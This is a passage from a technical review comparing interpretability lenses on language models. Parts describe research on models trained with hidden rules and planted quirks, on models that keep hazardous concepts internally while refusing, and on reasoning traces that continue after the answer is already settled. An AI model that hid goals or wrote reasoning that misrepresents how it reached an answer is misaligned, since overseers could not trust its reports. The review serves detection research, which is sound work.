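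Word frequency accounted for part of both lenses' scores. The learned offset in GPT-2's final normalisation gives each token a bonus, which is the same under both lenses. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, this bonus correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Without it, the logit lens's rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of 50,257. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, but much of the logit lens's apparent success at the first layer came from the bonus for common words, which is the same regardless of the prompt.

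In a further experiment, the author kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, and the J-lens now won at 7 of 11 layers on the main metric, recovery of the next token. But its top tokens were fillers such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. A readout that depends little on the prompt can therefore score well on this metric.

Even a sound measure of how well a lens recovers the next token would not measure how well it recovers intermediates. The J-lens also predicted the next token worse than the logit lens at most layers of Sonnet 4.5, so we would expect it to do worse on GPT-2 too, though perhaps not by so much.

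The second test is more relevant, because the J-lens averages over later positions and should be good at anticipating words. The test compared the log-probabilities that the lenses gave, at layer 9 of the small model, to the tokens one to five positions ahead. The J-lens's were 8 to 9 nats lower at every distance, so it gave those tokens several thousand times less probability. In the medium model the gap was 5.0 nats at the first position and between 6.8 and 7.3 at the others. The gap was therefore smaller in the medium model at every distance, although the author concludes that it widens with scale. The medium model does show a larger difference between the gap at the first position and the gaps at later ones.

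This result counts against the J-lens on GPT-2, with two reservations. First, a lens can get poor log-probabilities because its scores have the wrong overall scale, even if it ranks the words well. Second, the test uses the next five words of a text, which the model may be about to write, whereas an intermediate may never be written, so the test may not show how well the lens finds intermediates.

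One author, a self-described beginner, ran the study on two small models from a family in which the logit lens works unusually well. The study is a good reason to test the J-lens on each new model before trusting its null results. It doesn't show which lens is better at finding hidden steps, because it didn't test for them.

### Images in a text-only model

A much larger model gave nearly the opposite result. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder to language models that had only processed text. They left both unchanged and trained a small projector between them. The projector has about 50 million parameters and turns each image patch into a vector that the language model receives like a token. Their largest test of the two lenses used GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters and 78 layers.

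The experiment tested which part of this system recognises an object. In a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" on almost every patch in the early layers, and "dog" began to rank higher on the dog's own patches only in the middle of the model. This suggests that the language model gradually identifies what the patches show. With the J-lens, "dog" already ranked higher on those patches from layer 12, while "grass" still ranked higher on the surrounding ones. This result suggests instead that the vision side supplies the concept and the language model only translates it into words.

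Either lens might simply prefer one word to the other. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control on six pictures of dogs and six of cats, with the outlines of the animals marked. Their score is

$$P(\text{“dog” beats “cat”}\mid\text{dog patch}) - P(\text{“dog” beats “cat”}\mid\text{cat patch})$$

so a lens that always prefers "dog" scores zero. The J-lens told the animals apart from the first layer. The logit lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and its score fell to around zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43. Until about layer 45, it preferred "dog" even on the patches that showed a cat.

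Only two words competed in this test, so a crowded vocabulary or a strict top-100 threshold can't explain the logit lens's failure. More likely, the image and text vectors pointed in different directions. When the image vectors entered the model, their cosine with the closest word embedding averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. The cosine between the average image vector and the average text vector rose from 0.02 at entry to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer.

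A linear probe on the projector's output gives independent evidence that the content was present early. It separated patches showing the object from background patches with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the language model's layers added at most 0.03. But separating an object from its background is easier than telling a dog from a cat, so the probe confirms only part of the J-lens result. The J-lens also had an advantage because Lee and colleagues fitted it on 23 images passed through the same projector instead of on ordinary text.

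The J-lens's advantage did not carry over to smaller models. Lee and colleagues ran the same test on versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the two larger ones, the J-lens separated the animals weakly and did worse in deeper layers, and in the smallest it succeeded only in the last layers. The logit lens gave the stronger signal in the late layers of all three. They describe these results without showing the data. They also point out that the Qwen models differ from GLM in family and in part of their training as well as in size, so four models can't show which difference matters. All four models answered questions about the images correctly, so their answers did not indicate which lens would work.

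Two-thirds of a model's depth is at best a place to start testing the logit lens. Three of these figures are close to it: layer 50 of 78 in GLM-5.2 (64%), layer 21 of 32 in GPT-Neo-2.7B (66%), and the point in Sonnet 4.5 where the lens began to show intermediates (about 62%). But the figures concern different things, namely image patches, next words and hidden steps, and each study had its own standard for success. Using only layers beyond two-thirds would also discard many layers of GPT-2 in which the lens gives sensible guesses.

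### Two trained versions of one model

A result may not carry over after further training, even to a model with the same architecture and starting weights. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studies model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can test whether interpretability methods find it. One published set, Pando, consists of versions of Google's gemma-2-2b-it that follow a hidden rule when advising whether to buy a car. Its creators used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers.

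Wang and colleagues made counterparts of 80 of these models. For each one, they started again from gemma-2-2b-it and taught it the same rule with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. They accepted a counterpart only if it followed the rule in at least 95% of test cases, the standard the original creators had used, so the two versions of each model gave nearly the same advice.

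To test a tool, one language model was given ten of the organism's decisions and the tool's output, and guessed the rule. A second language model then applied the guess to 90 new cases. Wang and colleagues closely examined one pair in which accuracy with logit-lens readouts was 0.56 for the original version and 0.76 for the retrained one, leaving out the best and worst of five runs for each. With all five runs included, the averages were 0.60 and 0.72. The true rule depends mostly on brand, rejecting 84% of BMWs and accepting 85% of Toyotas. The guesser named only price in four of the five runs with the original's readouts, but named both brand and price in four of the five with the retrained version's.

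The change is visible in the readouts. The table gives the number of times brand names appeared among the top tokens, summed over the layers, for the ten decisions the guesser saw.

| Decision | Top 50, original | Top 50, retrained | Top 10, original | Top 10, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW rejected (6 cases) | 60 | 77 | 13 | 64 |
| BMW accepted (2 cases) | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Toyota accepted (2 cases) | 22 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

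The original and retrained versions follow the same rule, but the absence of brand names from the top 10 means something different in each. In the original version, brand names reached the top 10 about twice per case whether the model rejected or accepted the BMW, so their absence at a given layer would tell us almost nothing about the decision. In the retrained version, they reached it about eleven times per rejected BMW and never for an accepted one, so their absence is associated with acceptance.

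Wang and colleagues interpret the change to mean that the lens now shows the brand in cases where the brand decides the outcome. The Toyota row fits this poorly, since the rule usually accepts a Toyota because of its brand, yet the brand almost disappeared from the readout. It is hard to conclude more from the row's two cases. The brand is also stated in the prompt, so this doesn't test whether the lens can find an unstated intermediate.

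The rise from 0.56 to 0.76 comes from this one pair, but evidence from all 80 pairs also suggests that training affects the lens. Wang and colleagues tested whether rule recovery improved most where retraining had best preserved the model's general abilities and natural style. For the logit lens, changes in abilities and style explained 25% of the variation in improvement beyond what the depth of the decision rule explained, compared with 1% for a guesser who saw the ten decisions but no tool output. The guesser serves as a negative control because an easier rule would have helped it too.

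The pattern also appeared in 19 versions of a small OLMo model with planted quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. Versions trained with DPO gave quirk-related words more probability under the logit lens than versions trained on examples or documents. Among the five submarine versions, the three DPO models scored about 0.0007 to 0.0009 and the other two scored 0.00016. Wang and colleagues describe the link between a model's general abilities and its readability as a correlation, and it doesn't always hold. In a third set of models, with planted biases in medical reasoning, the J-lens showed more bias-related words in the more capable models for one bias and fewer for another.

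Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for chat. On one set of texts it matched the final output about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna, and on the other it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse. Fine-tuning had apparently preserved most of what the lens relies on. But this test measured how well the lens predicts the output on average, and that average can hold steady while a particular concept, such as the brand of a car, becomes easier or harder to see. Ni and Zou were more cautious. The ready-made J-lens for Gemma came from the base model, so they fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned version they were studying and kept the old one as a secondary readout.

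## Published findings rerun with a second lens

Few studies measure how sensitive a lens is on the model they examine. More often, researchers repeat part of an analysis with a second readout and report whether the result holds. The rerun takes little extra compute because it can reuse the same activations, but its value depends heavily on the cutoff and on how independent the two readouts are.

### Four names just outside the top 10

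*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* investigates whether Minerva-7B, a model trained mostly on Italian and English text, can hold a true fact internally while accepting a falsehood in its answer. The test used five ways of asserting a falsehood about each of 25 facts. The most effective was to presuppose the falsehood and ask about something else, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Minerva went wrong on 18 facts in this form, and on one to four in each of the other forms.

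That result doesn't depend on a lens. The lenses are used to check whether the true name was still present in the 29 cases where the model went wrong. The paper counts a name as present if it ranks in the top 10 within a band of eleven middle-to-late layers. In the London example, the true name is "Paris", which is in neither the prompt nor the expected answer. The J-lens found the true name in 25 of the 29 cases and the logit lens in 21.

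The four names that only the J-lens found were all close to the cutoff, ranking 8th or 9th under the J-lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens. At other cutoffs, the J-lens found 5 names in first place, 20 in the top 5 and still 25 in the top 25. With a cutoff of 25, the logit lens would therefore have found at least as many names as the J-lens. The comparison between the lenses thus depends on the cutoff, although the paper describes its findings as unaffected by the choice of cutoff between 5 and 25. That description may be true of the J-lens count.

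If all 25 J-lens findings are real, the logit lens detected 84% of them (Wilson interval 65% to 94%), which would make it fairly sensitive in these layers of Minerva. But the paper has no positive control for either lens, and some of the J-lens findings may be false positives. At 16% of the model's depth, the J-lens list for a question about the *Mona Lisa* already included several competing painters. If such lists persist into later layers, "Leonardo" could reach the top 10 as one painter among several, even if the model doesn't connect him with the painting.

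The rank of another painter on the same prompt would show how likely this is. The paper gives false-positive counts for a trained probe but not for the lenses, on the grounds that a lens produces a rank and not a decision. But the top-10 rule turns the rank into a decision, so false positives can be counted for a lens too. As a positive control, the study could have used two-step questions in Italian that require the same names and that Minerva answers correctly.

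The rerun rules out the possibility that the matrix $J_\ell$ created the 21 findings that also appear under the logit lens. The paper also concludes that the J-lens is needed to detect that a truth is present, and that anyone who wants these verdicts has to fit one. Four borderline cases ($p = 0.125$) are too few to support that advice. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that this test alone doesn't establish the gap.

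### A contrast that shrinks without the Jacobian

A larger comparison gives the J-lens a clearer advantage. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of models that refuse harmful requests about equally often but were trained differently. One model in each pair received only safety training, while the other was trained on 1,000 harmful examples before receiving the same safety training. The comparison tests whether the second model still has more hazardous concepts available internally while it refuses.

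Yang and colleagues read the top 20 tokens at four positions in each response and at layers between 45% and 90% of the model's depth. A language model judged whether each token named a harmful goal or method relevant to the request, without being told which model the token came from. The score is the average number of such tokens per list in the previously exposed model, minus the average in the other model. To test the measurement, they changed the readout while keeping the activations and prompts fixed. They used one training run for each of three sizes of Qwen1.5.

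| Readout | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens fitted to each model separately | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Same, top 10 tokens only | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| One J-lens, fitted to the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

A score of 0.111 means about one extra hazardous word in every nine lists of twenty. Under the logit lens, the contrast shrinks to less than half its size in the two larger models and disappears in the smallest. The J-lens shows a larger contrast with ten tokens per list than the logit lens does with twenty. Yang and colleagues also tested the difference between the lenses directly, which *Retrieved but Not Read* did not do. They used the same prompts for both lenses, and the 95% interval for the J-lens's gain was above zero at every size.

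Fitting a separate J-lens to each model produces two different matrices, and this difference could add hazardous words to one model's lists even if the activations were alike. Using a single J-lens for both models rules this out, and the contrast remains. Yang and colleagues also made three new fits for the 4B models on different texts and got results close to the original.

But the same readout makes it harder to treat a larger contrast as a sign of a better lens. It is fitted to neither of the models being compared, yet at 4B it gives a contrast of 0.302, two and a half times that from the lenses fitted to the models themselves. The direction of the effect is fairly stable across readouts, but its size depends so much on the matrix that it is a poor measure of how much more hazardous content one model holds.

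Yang and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian "strengthens detection" of the hidden difference, which assumes that the difference exists. This is reasonable for the 4B and 7B models, since the logit lens shows a contrast in the same direction. For the 0.5B model, the logit lens may be too insensitive, or the contrast may depend on something the Jacobian adds. To help decide between these explanations, the researchers could apply the logit lens to a version of the small model that openly writes the hazardous words, shortly before it writes them. This positive control would show whether the logit lens can find such words in these layers at all. Two models with the same training history would serve as a negative control, because any contrast between them would be noise.

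The average over layers also doesn't show where the logit lens loses the contrast. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the band from 45% to 90% includes layers where the logit lens hardly works and others where it works fairly well. If Qwen1.5 is similar, the two lenses might agree well in the upper half of the band.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens as its main instrument to test whether models that write out their reasoning before answering settle on the answer at the point where the text reaches it. At the end of each written step, Li and colleagues read the probability of the correct answer token under the logit lens and count the model as committed if that probability is above 0.3. A step is aligned if the model is committed and the answer has already appeared in the text, or if neither is true. Across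 nine models and seven sets of problems, an average of 61.9% of steps were aligned.

To validate the logit lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt and has the model describe it. Over 8,864 steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers. In the other 24.4%, only Patchscopes found the answer. The researchers call the logit lens a "conservative estimator" because it almost never found an answer that Patchscopes missed.

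The agreement rate combines two very different cases, steps where both methods found the answer and steps where neither did. If $b$ is the share of steps where both found it, the logit lens found this share of what Patchscopes found at middle layers:

$$\frac{b}{b + 0.244}$$

The share of Patchscopes' successes that the logit lens also finds depends on $b$, the fraction of all steps on which both methods find the answer. If $b$ is 0.50, that share is 67%, and if $b$ is 0.05, it is only 17%. It could not exceed 75.6%, even if both methods succeeded on every step where they agree. A broken lens that never found anything could also agree with Patchscopes on 75.6% of steps, and it would never find an answer that Patchscopes missed. Li and colleagues report the agreement and the disagreements but not $b$, so their figures can't show whether the lens works but misses some answers or doesn't work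 at all.

At the final layer, the two methods agreed on 74.7% of answers, the logit lens alone found 1.5%, and Patchscopes alone found 23.8%. There is no rotation to correct at that layer, so something other than the mismatch between layers must cause the disagreement. At the end of a reasoning step, the next word usually begins a new sentence, so the answer can be present without being a likely next word. Patchscopes alone found almost the same share at middle layers, so much of the disagreement there may have the same cause.

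Patchscopes could also be wrong, because it runs further layers of the model on the inserted activation, and those layers might compute an answer that the activation didn't yet contain. We would need to know how often Patchscopes outputs the answer when the activation doesn't contain it before counting the 24.4% as misses by the logit lens.

Li and colleagues also infer that their alignment scores are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow even if the logit lens's only errors are missed commitments. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the text reaches the answer at step 8. If the lens shows commitment from step 6, eight of the ten steps are aligned. If the model had really committed at step 3, only five are, so the reported score was too high. When the text reaches the answer before the lens detects commitment, correcting the lens raises the score. Missed commitments can therefore bias the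 average in either direction.

The second check, against a tuned lens, looks much stronger. Across four combinations of model and problem set, the two lenses gave the same label on 99.2% to 100% of steps. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens's assumption of linearity doesn't bias their results. But a tuned lens is also linear, apart from its offset, so if a model stored its answer in a nonlinear form, both lenses could miss it and still agree.

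The training makes the agreement even less informative. Li and colleagues fitted the tuned lens on 30 problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in this check, a full affine map has about 12.8 million parameters per layer, and 30 worked solutions are little data for fitting that many. If training started from the identity map, as it did in *Surrogate Fidelity*, the tuned lens may have stayed close to the logit lens because training changed it little. The agreement would have been better evidence if the tuned lens had learned a very different readout. Li and colleagues could have shown that the tuned lens had learned something by reporting how much better it predicts the model's output on new problems than the logit lens does.

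Two lenses can also agree often on a yes-or-no label just because one label is rare. If each lens found the answer in 1% of steps, and never in the same ones, they would still agree on 98% of steps. The agreement with the tuned lens, like the agreement with Patchscopes, therefore doesn't show how often both lenses found the answer.

The results of the two checks are also hard to reconcile. If the tuned lens gives nearly the same labels as the logit lens, it presumably disagrees with Patchscopes about as often as the logit lens does. Either both lenses miss the same content, or Patchscopes finds too much. The tuned lens can't show which, because it shares the parts of the logit lens that could be at fault.

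### When a low reading becomes a finding

A missed answer matters more when a study interprets low readings as facts about the model. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatched steps into types, and 58.0% of the labels were "confabulated steps", in which the answer's probability under the lens changes by less than 0.02. They interpret these as steps where the model has already settled on its answer and keeps writing plausible reasoning. But a step also meets the definition if the text has already given the answer while the lens probability stays near zero, and then the flat reading could mean that the lens isn't working.

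Something similar happened with Gemma 3 27B. That model compresses its output scores, which kept the probabilities too low for three of the other types to register, so all 5,880 of its mismatches were labelled as confabulated steps. Li and colleagues identify this as an artefact and show that the overall share falls only to 56.5% without the model. They also examined 1,704 confabulated steps from other models and found that the average answer probability was 0.851 and the answer never changed during a step. In that sample, the lens was mostly detecting the answer, but the sample covers fewer than 2% of the steps with this label, so the problem could still occur elsewhere.

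One of Li and colleagues' examples is close to a failed positive control. Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum of an expression. In its second step, it derived a lower bound and wrote its value, 16, which is the correct answer. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The model had just computed and written the number, so it is hard to argue that the information was absent at the first reading. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may track commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

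The same caution applies to their claim that commitment comes late in the layers. Under the logit lens, the answer's probability is close to chance in early layers and often rises sharply near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise usually happens in the last 13% of the layers. The answer may be determined that late, but we would see the same curve if it were determined earlier and stored in directions that only the last layers turn towards the unembedding. The comparison with Patchscopes at middle layers somewhat supports the second explanation, although it has the problems described above. A control would need cases where the answer is demonstrably determined by the middle layers. If the lens showed the answer in those cases, low readings elsewhere would be evidence that the answer is determined late.

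*Surrogate Fidelity* also reports a curve that starts low, but its measure is less exposed to some of the logit lens's faults. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the study takes the difference between the scores for "true" and "false" at each layer and calculates how well these differences correlate between two models. The correlation isn't affected by a bias that is the same for every question or by a difference in scale. Other words in the vocabulary can't obscure the answer either, because only the scores for the two labels are compared.

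Over ten pairs of open models, the correlation was low in early layers and began to rise about halfway through. The same pattern appeared when the study removed one sentence at a time and correlated the resulting changes. To check whether any two words would show this pattern, the study repeated the analysis with 256 random word pairs, such as "fun" and "new", and found that agreement between models fell with depth. The rise in the later layers is therefore specific to the task, and the paper suggests only a "task-specific cause".

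The random words are a negative control, so they support the rise in later layers but not the low earlier values. Two models might already represent the answer similarly in early layers, but the correlation would still be low if they did so along directions that neither unembedding decodes. The small rerun with a tuned lens can't rule this out, because that lens started as a copy of the logit lens and may still miss the same directions.

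### The outcomes compared

Only the Qwen1.5 comparison below tests the difference between two lenses on a large set of prompts. None of the five comparisons includes a case that would show whether the logit lens can detect the relevant content in the layers where it detected little. The last column gives the explanation that each study's checks make less likely.

| Study and readouts | Control for the lens | Outcome | Less likely after the checks |
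|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*: J-lens, then logit lens | none | both found 21 names; only the J-lens found 4 more | that $J_\ell$ created the 21 shared findings |
| Yang and colleagues: J-lens, then logit lens | none with known content | both positive at 4B and 7B; only the J-lens at 0.5B | that separately fitted matrices created the contrast |
| Li and colleagues: logit lens, then Patchscopes | match with the output at the last layer, which holds by construction | only Patchscopes found the answer in about 24% of steps; the rest mixes shared findings and shared nulls | that the logit lens often finds answers Patchscopes doesn't |
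| Li and colleagues: logit lens, then tuned lens | as above | same label in at least 99.2% of steps, again a mixture | very little, as the lenses may be nearly identical |
| *Surrogate Fidelity*: logit lens, then tuned lens | random word pairs (negative control) | no clear difference between the lenses | that any pair of words would show the late rise |

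## Evidence from interventions and trained probes

All three lenses share the unembedding, so another lens of the same kind can't settle every disagreement between them. An intervention changes the vector inside the model and measures the effect on the answer. A trained probe reads the vector along whatever direction best separates labelled examples. Both can reveal content that the logit lens missed and help confirm that a positive control contains what it should.

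### Three interventions on one question

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens might show "spider" halfway through the model while the logit lens doesn't.

Ablation removes a concept. The researcher chooses a direction $v$ for "spider", subtracts the part of the residual stream that lies along it, and lets the remaining layers run:

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

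If ablating $v$ makes "8" much less likely, later layers were using something along $v$, though not necessarily "spider", because many kinds of damage could make the right answer less likely. If nothing changes, the model may not use the concept, or $v$ may be a poor match for the direction it does use. For example, if later layers read "spider" along a direction whose cosine with $v$ is 0.7, ablating $v$ leaves 51% of the concept in place ($1 - 0.7^2$). At a cosine of 0.3, it leaves 91%.

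A swap gives a more specific result. The researcher measures how much of the "spider" direction $v_s$ and the "ant" direction $v_t$ the vector contains, and exchanges the two amounts, $c_s$ and $c_t$. The formula that Gurnee and colleagues use for this simplifies to

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

If the model answers "6" after the swap, as Sonnet 4.5 did, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because it would be unlikely to produce the number of legs on an ant. The swap also partly tests whether "spider" was present. If the vector contains no more "spider" than "ant", then $c_s - c_t$ is close to zero and the swap changes almost nothing. Steering adds a fixed amount of "ant" whether or not "spider" is present, so it could produce "6" in a model that had never represented "spider". It therefore shows only that the model can use the "ant" direction.

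Activation patching doesn't require a direction. The researcher also runs "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", copies the vector from one layer and position of that run, and replaces the vector at the same place in the spider run with it. If the answer changes from 8 to 6, the copied vector carried information that distinguishes the two questions, and later layers used it. But the vector holds everything the model had computed at that point, so the result doesn't show whether the later layers used "bee" or an already computed "6".

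### Effects of the lenses' directions

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the direction that each lens assigns to the intermediate in multi-step questions and measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence. Ablating J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. They also used each lens's directions to swap the intermediate for a different one. J-lens swaps produced the answer implied by the new intermediate substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses in all three Claude models they tested (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5).

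The ablation result is weaker evidence than the swap result. J-lens directions are by definition those that most affect later output, so removing one might disturb the output more even when it holds little of the concept. Ablating the J-lens directions of unrelated words would show how large this effect is. The swap result is harder to explain this way because the swap has to produce a particular new answer. It suggests that J-lens directions are closer than logit-lens directions to the ones the model uses. When only the J-lens finds an intermediate, it is therefore more plausible that the logit lens missed it.

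In a larger test of J-lens swaps on 50 two-step questions, the new answer ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku and 70% on both Sonnet and Opus. To check whether these swaps worked only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model was apparently using the intermediate before it had the answer.

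*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* did not reproduce this pattern on Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related. Until someone resolves this, those questions are doubtful positive controls.

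The same method can check the control questions about Skien and its currency. The researcher replaces the model's internal representation of "Norway" with that of "Japan" and sees whether the answer changes from krone to yen. If it does on most of the questions, the model represents the country and uses it, and the logit lens should be able to detect it. But measuring the lens's sensitivity only on the questions where the swap worked would overstate it, because those are probably the questions where the country is represented most strongly.

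### Vectors built without a lens

A researcher can also derive the direction from the model's activations, without using a lens. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the problem "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" on Opus 4.5. In the J-lens readout, 21 first ranked first around layer 71 (on their scale from 0 to 100), 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, in the final layers.

They then averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, and separately over many in which it had some other value. They added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at a single layer and measured whether the model moved towards the answer that the other value implies. Replacing 21 changed the answer when done around layer 71, replacing 42 when done around layer 79, and replacing 49 only when done in the last few layers. They built these vectors without using the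 Jacobian or the unembedding, so an error in the J-lens can't explain why the layers match. The reviewer therefore considers this significant corroboration.

Replacing 21 had no effect at layers well before or after layer 71, but that isn't evidence that those layers lack the number. A model that computes 21 around layer 71 may overwrite a value inserted earlier, and once it has computed 42, changing 21 no longer has an effect. Patching finds the layers where changing the content affects the output, while a lens may still show the content after the model has stopped using it.

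In a related experiment on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used J-lens swaps to replace different intermediates with the number 63. Replacing 42 raised the probability of 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The model was therefore calculating with the inserted number, and the result depended on which intermediate the number replaced.

### Transplants between filler tokens

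Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, paired the logit lens with another intervention that needs no lens. They asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and placed meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Filler helped both models, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on sums that required looking up a single fact. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract covers three kinds of task, and a longer version adds systems of equations.

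The logit lens showed the steps of the calculation at the filler positions. When Brauer and colleagues ranked only the number tokens, the first atomic number appeared most often at the early dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. They repeated the reading with a J-lens on 244 sums that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly. The table gives the share of cases in which the correct number ranked first, at the best layer and position for each lens.

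| Number | Best layer | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 50 | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Second atomic number | 51 | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sum | 59 | 88.5% | 88.1% |

Both lenses did best at the same layer and position for each number. But DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so all three readings come from the last fifth of the model, where the two lenses also largely agree in Sonnet 4.5. The result is weak evidence that they would agree in the middle layers.

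Brauer and colleagues intervened on the model's key-value cache, which holds the vectors that attention stores for each position at every layer. Later positions use these vectors to determine which positions to attend to and what to copy from them. The researchers ran two questions that shared the number to be added but differed in the fact. They replaced the stored vectors at the filler positions of one run, the target, with those from the other, the donor. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the target's output and became the target's answer in 13% of cases. On systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place but came first in only 6.4% of cases, and most of the changed answers matched neither question's answer.

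The filler positions therefore contain information that affects the answer, though a transplant seldom replaces one answer with the other. One likely reason is that the target's own question is still in the cache. Filler reduced the answer position's attention to the question from 15.8% to 3–4% at layer 40, but the model could still use that attention to get information from the question.

A further transplant tested the logit lens's null results directly. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same second element and different first ones, separated from the answer by 50 dots. At 12 of the 53 filler positions, the logit lens had ranked the first atomic number top in more than 15% of examples at some layer. Transplanting only these positions moved the donor's answer up 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler region. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12 places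 and never produced the donor's answer. Most of the positions where the lens rarely found the number therefore apparently held little information about it that the model uses. This is unusually direct support for the logit lens's null results, but it concerns one model and one task, and the 12-place rise suggests that the lens did miss something.

When the lens doesn't find the correct sum in cases the models got wrong, that null result can be compared with cases they got right, using the same model, lens and positions. With ten dots, the correct sum was among DeepSeek V3's top ten number tokens in 54% of the cases it answered correctly but only 15% of those it got wrong. The two atomic numbers were at least as easy to find in the wrong cases. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had looked up the facts but failed to add them. The comparison isn't perfect, because in the correct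 cases the sum is also the word the model is about to output, which may make it easier to read.

A model answering a two-step question can also reach the intermediate answer too late to use it. Brauer and colleagues note that Biran and colleagues (2024) corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers to two-step questions by copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones.

### Probes and control tasks

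A linear probe learns its direction from examples. A researcher looking for the country in questions like the one about Skien collects activations from many such questions, labels each with its country, and trains a classifier that scores each country by a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The probe can find a country along any direction, including one that both lenses miss, even if the country has no token of its own.

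This freedom is also the probe's main weakness, because the probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model represents. DeepSeek V3's vectors have 7,168 coordinates, so if the training questions mention only a few hundred towns, a linear probe can usually memorize a label for each town, whether or not the model represents the town's country.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that identifies parts of speech, their control task gives each word a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The model can't have represented these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them from the training examples. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

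$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The researcher would assign each town a random "country" and train a second probe of the same kind on those labels. If the probes reach 95% on the real countries and 90% on the random ones, the first result is weak evidence about the model. If the second probe reaches only 20%, the first probably relies on something the model represents. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, an earlier language model, Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer but much higher selectivity at the second.

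Testing the probe on towns absent from its training also prevents it from memorising them. But the vector for "Skien" may resemble those of other Norwegian towns from the first layer onwards, and a probe could use that resemblance before the model has done anything with the country. Running the same probe on the input vectors shows how much of its accuracy comes from that resemblance.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged some of the lens readouts in the filler study, had a similar problem. Given the 50 highest-scoring tokens, it named both atomic numbers correctly in 82.3% of DeepSeek V3's cases. It still did so in 39.2% when Brauer and colleagues replaced the two numbers in the lists with random ones. The lists still contained element names, so the judge could presumably supply the numbers from its own knowledge.

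Even if a probe is selective, the model may not use the information it detects. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model does on 90 two-step questions. For each intermediate, they built a probe direction from average activations, much as they had for the arithmetic problem. They split this direction into a combination of at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder, then swapped intermediates along each part.

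| Direction swapped | Share of answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens direction for the word | 60% |
| Part of the probe made of J-lens directions | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The part made of J-lens directions accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the probe direction's variance but produced most of the effect. A probe could therefore identify the intermediate mainly from features that have little influence on the answer. The last row suggests that the rest of the probe direction also works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept back along J-lens directions.

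Lens readouts can also show content that the model isn't using for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the J-lens showed the language's name about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the model had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap.

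### When an intervention fails

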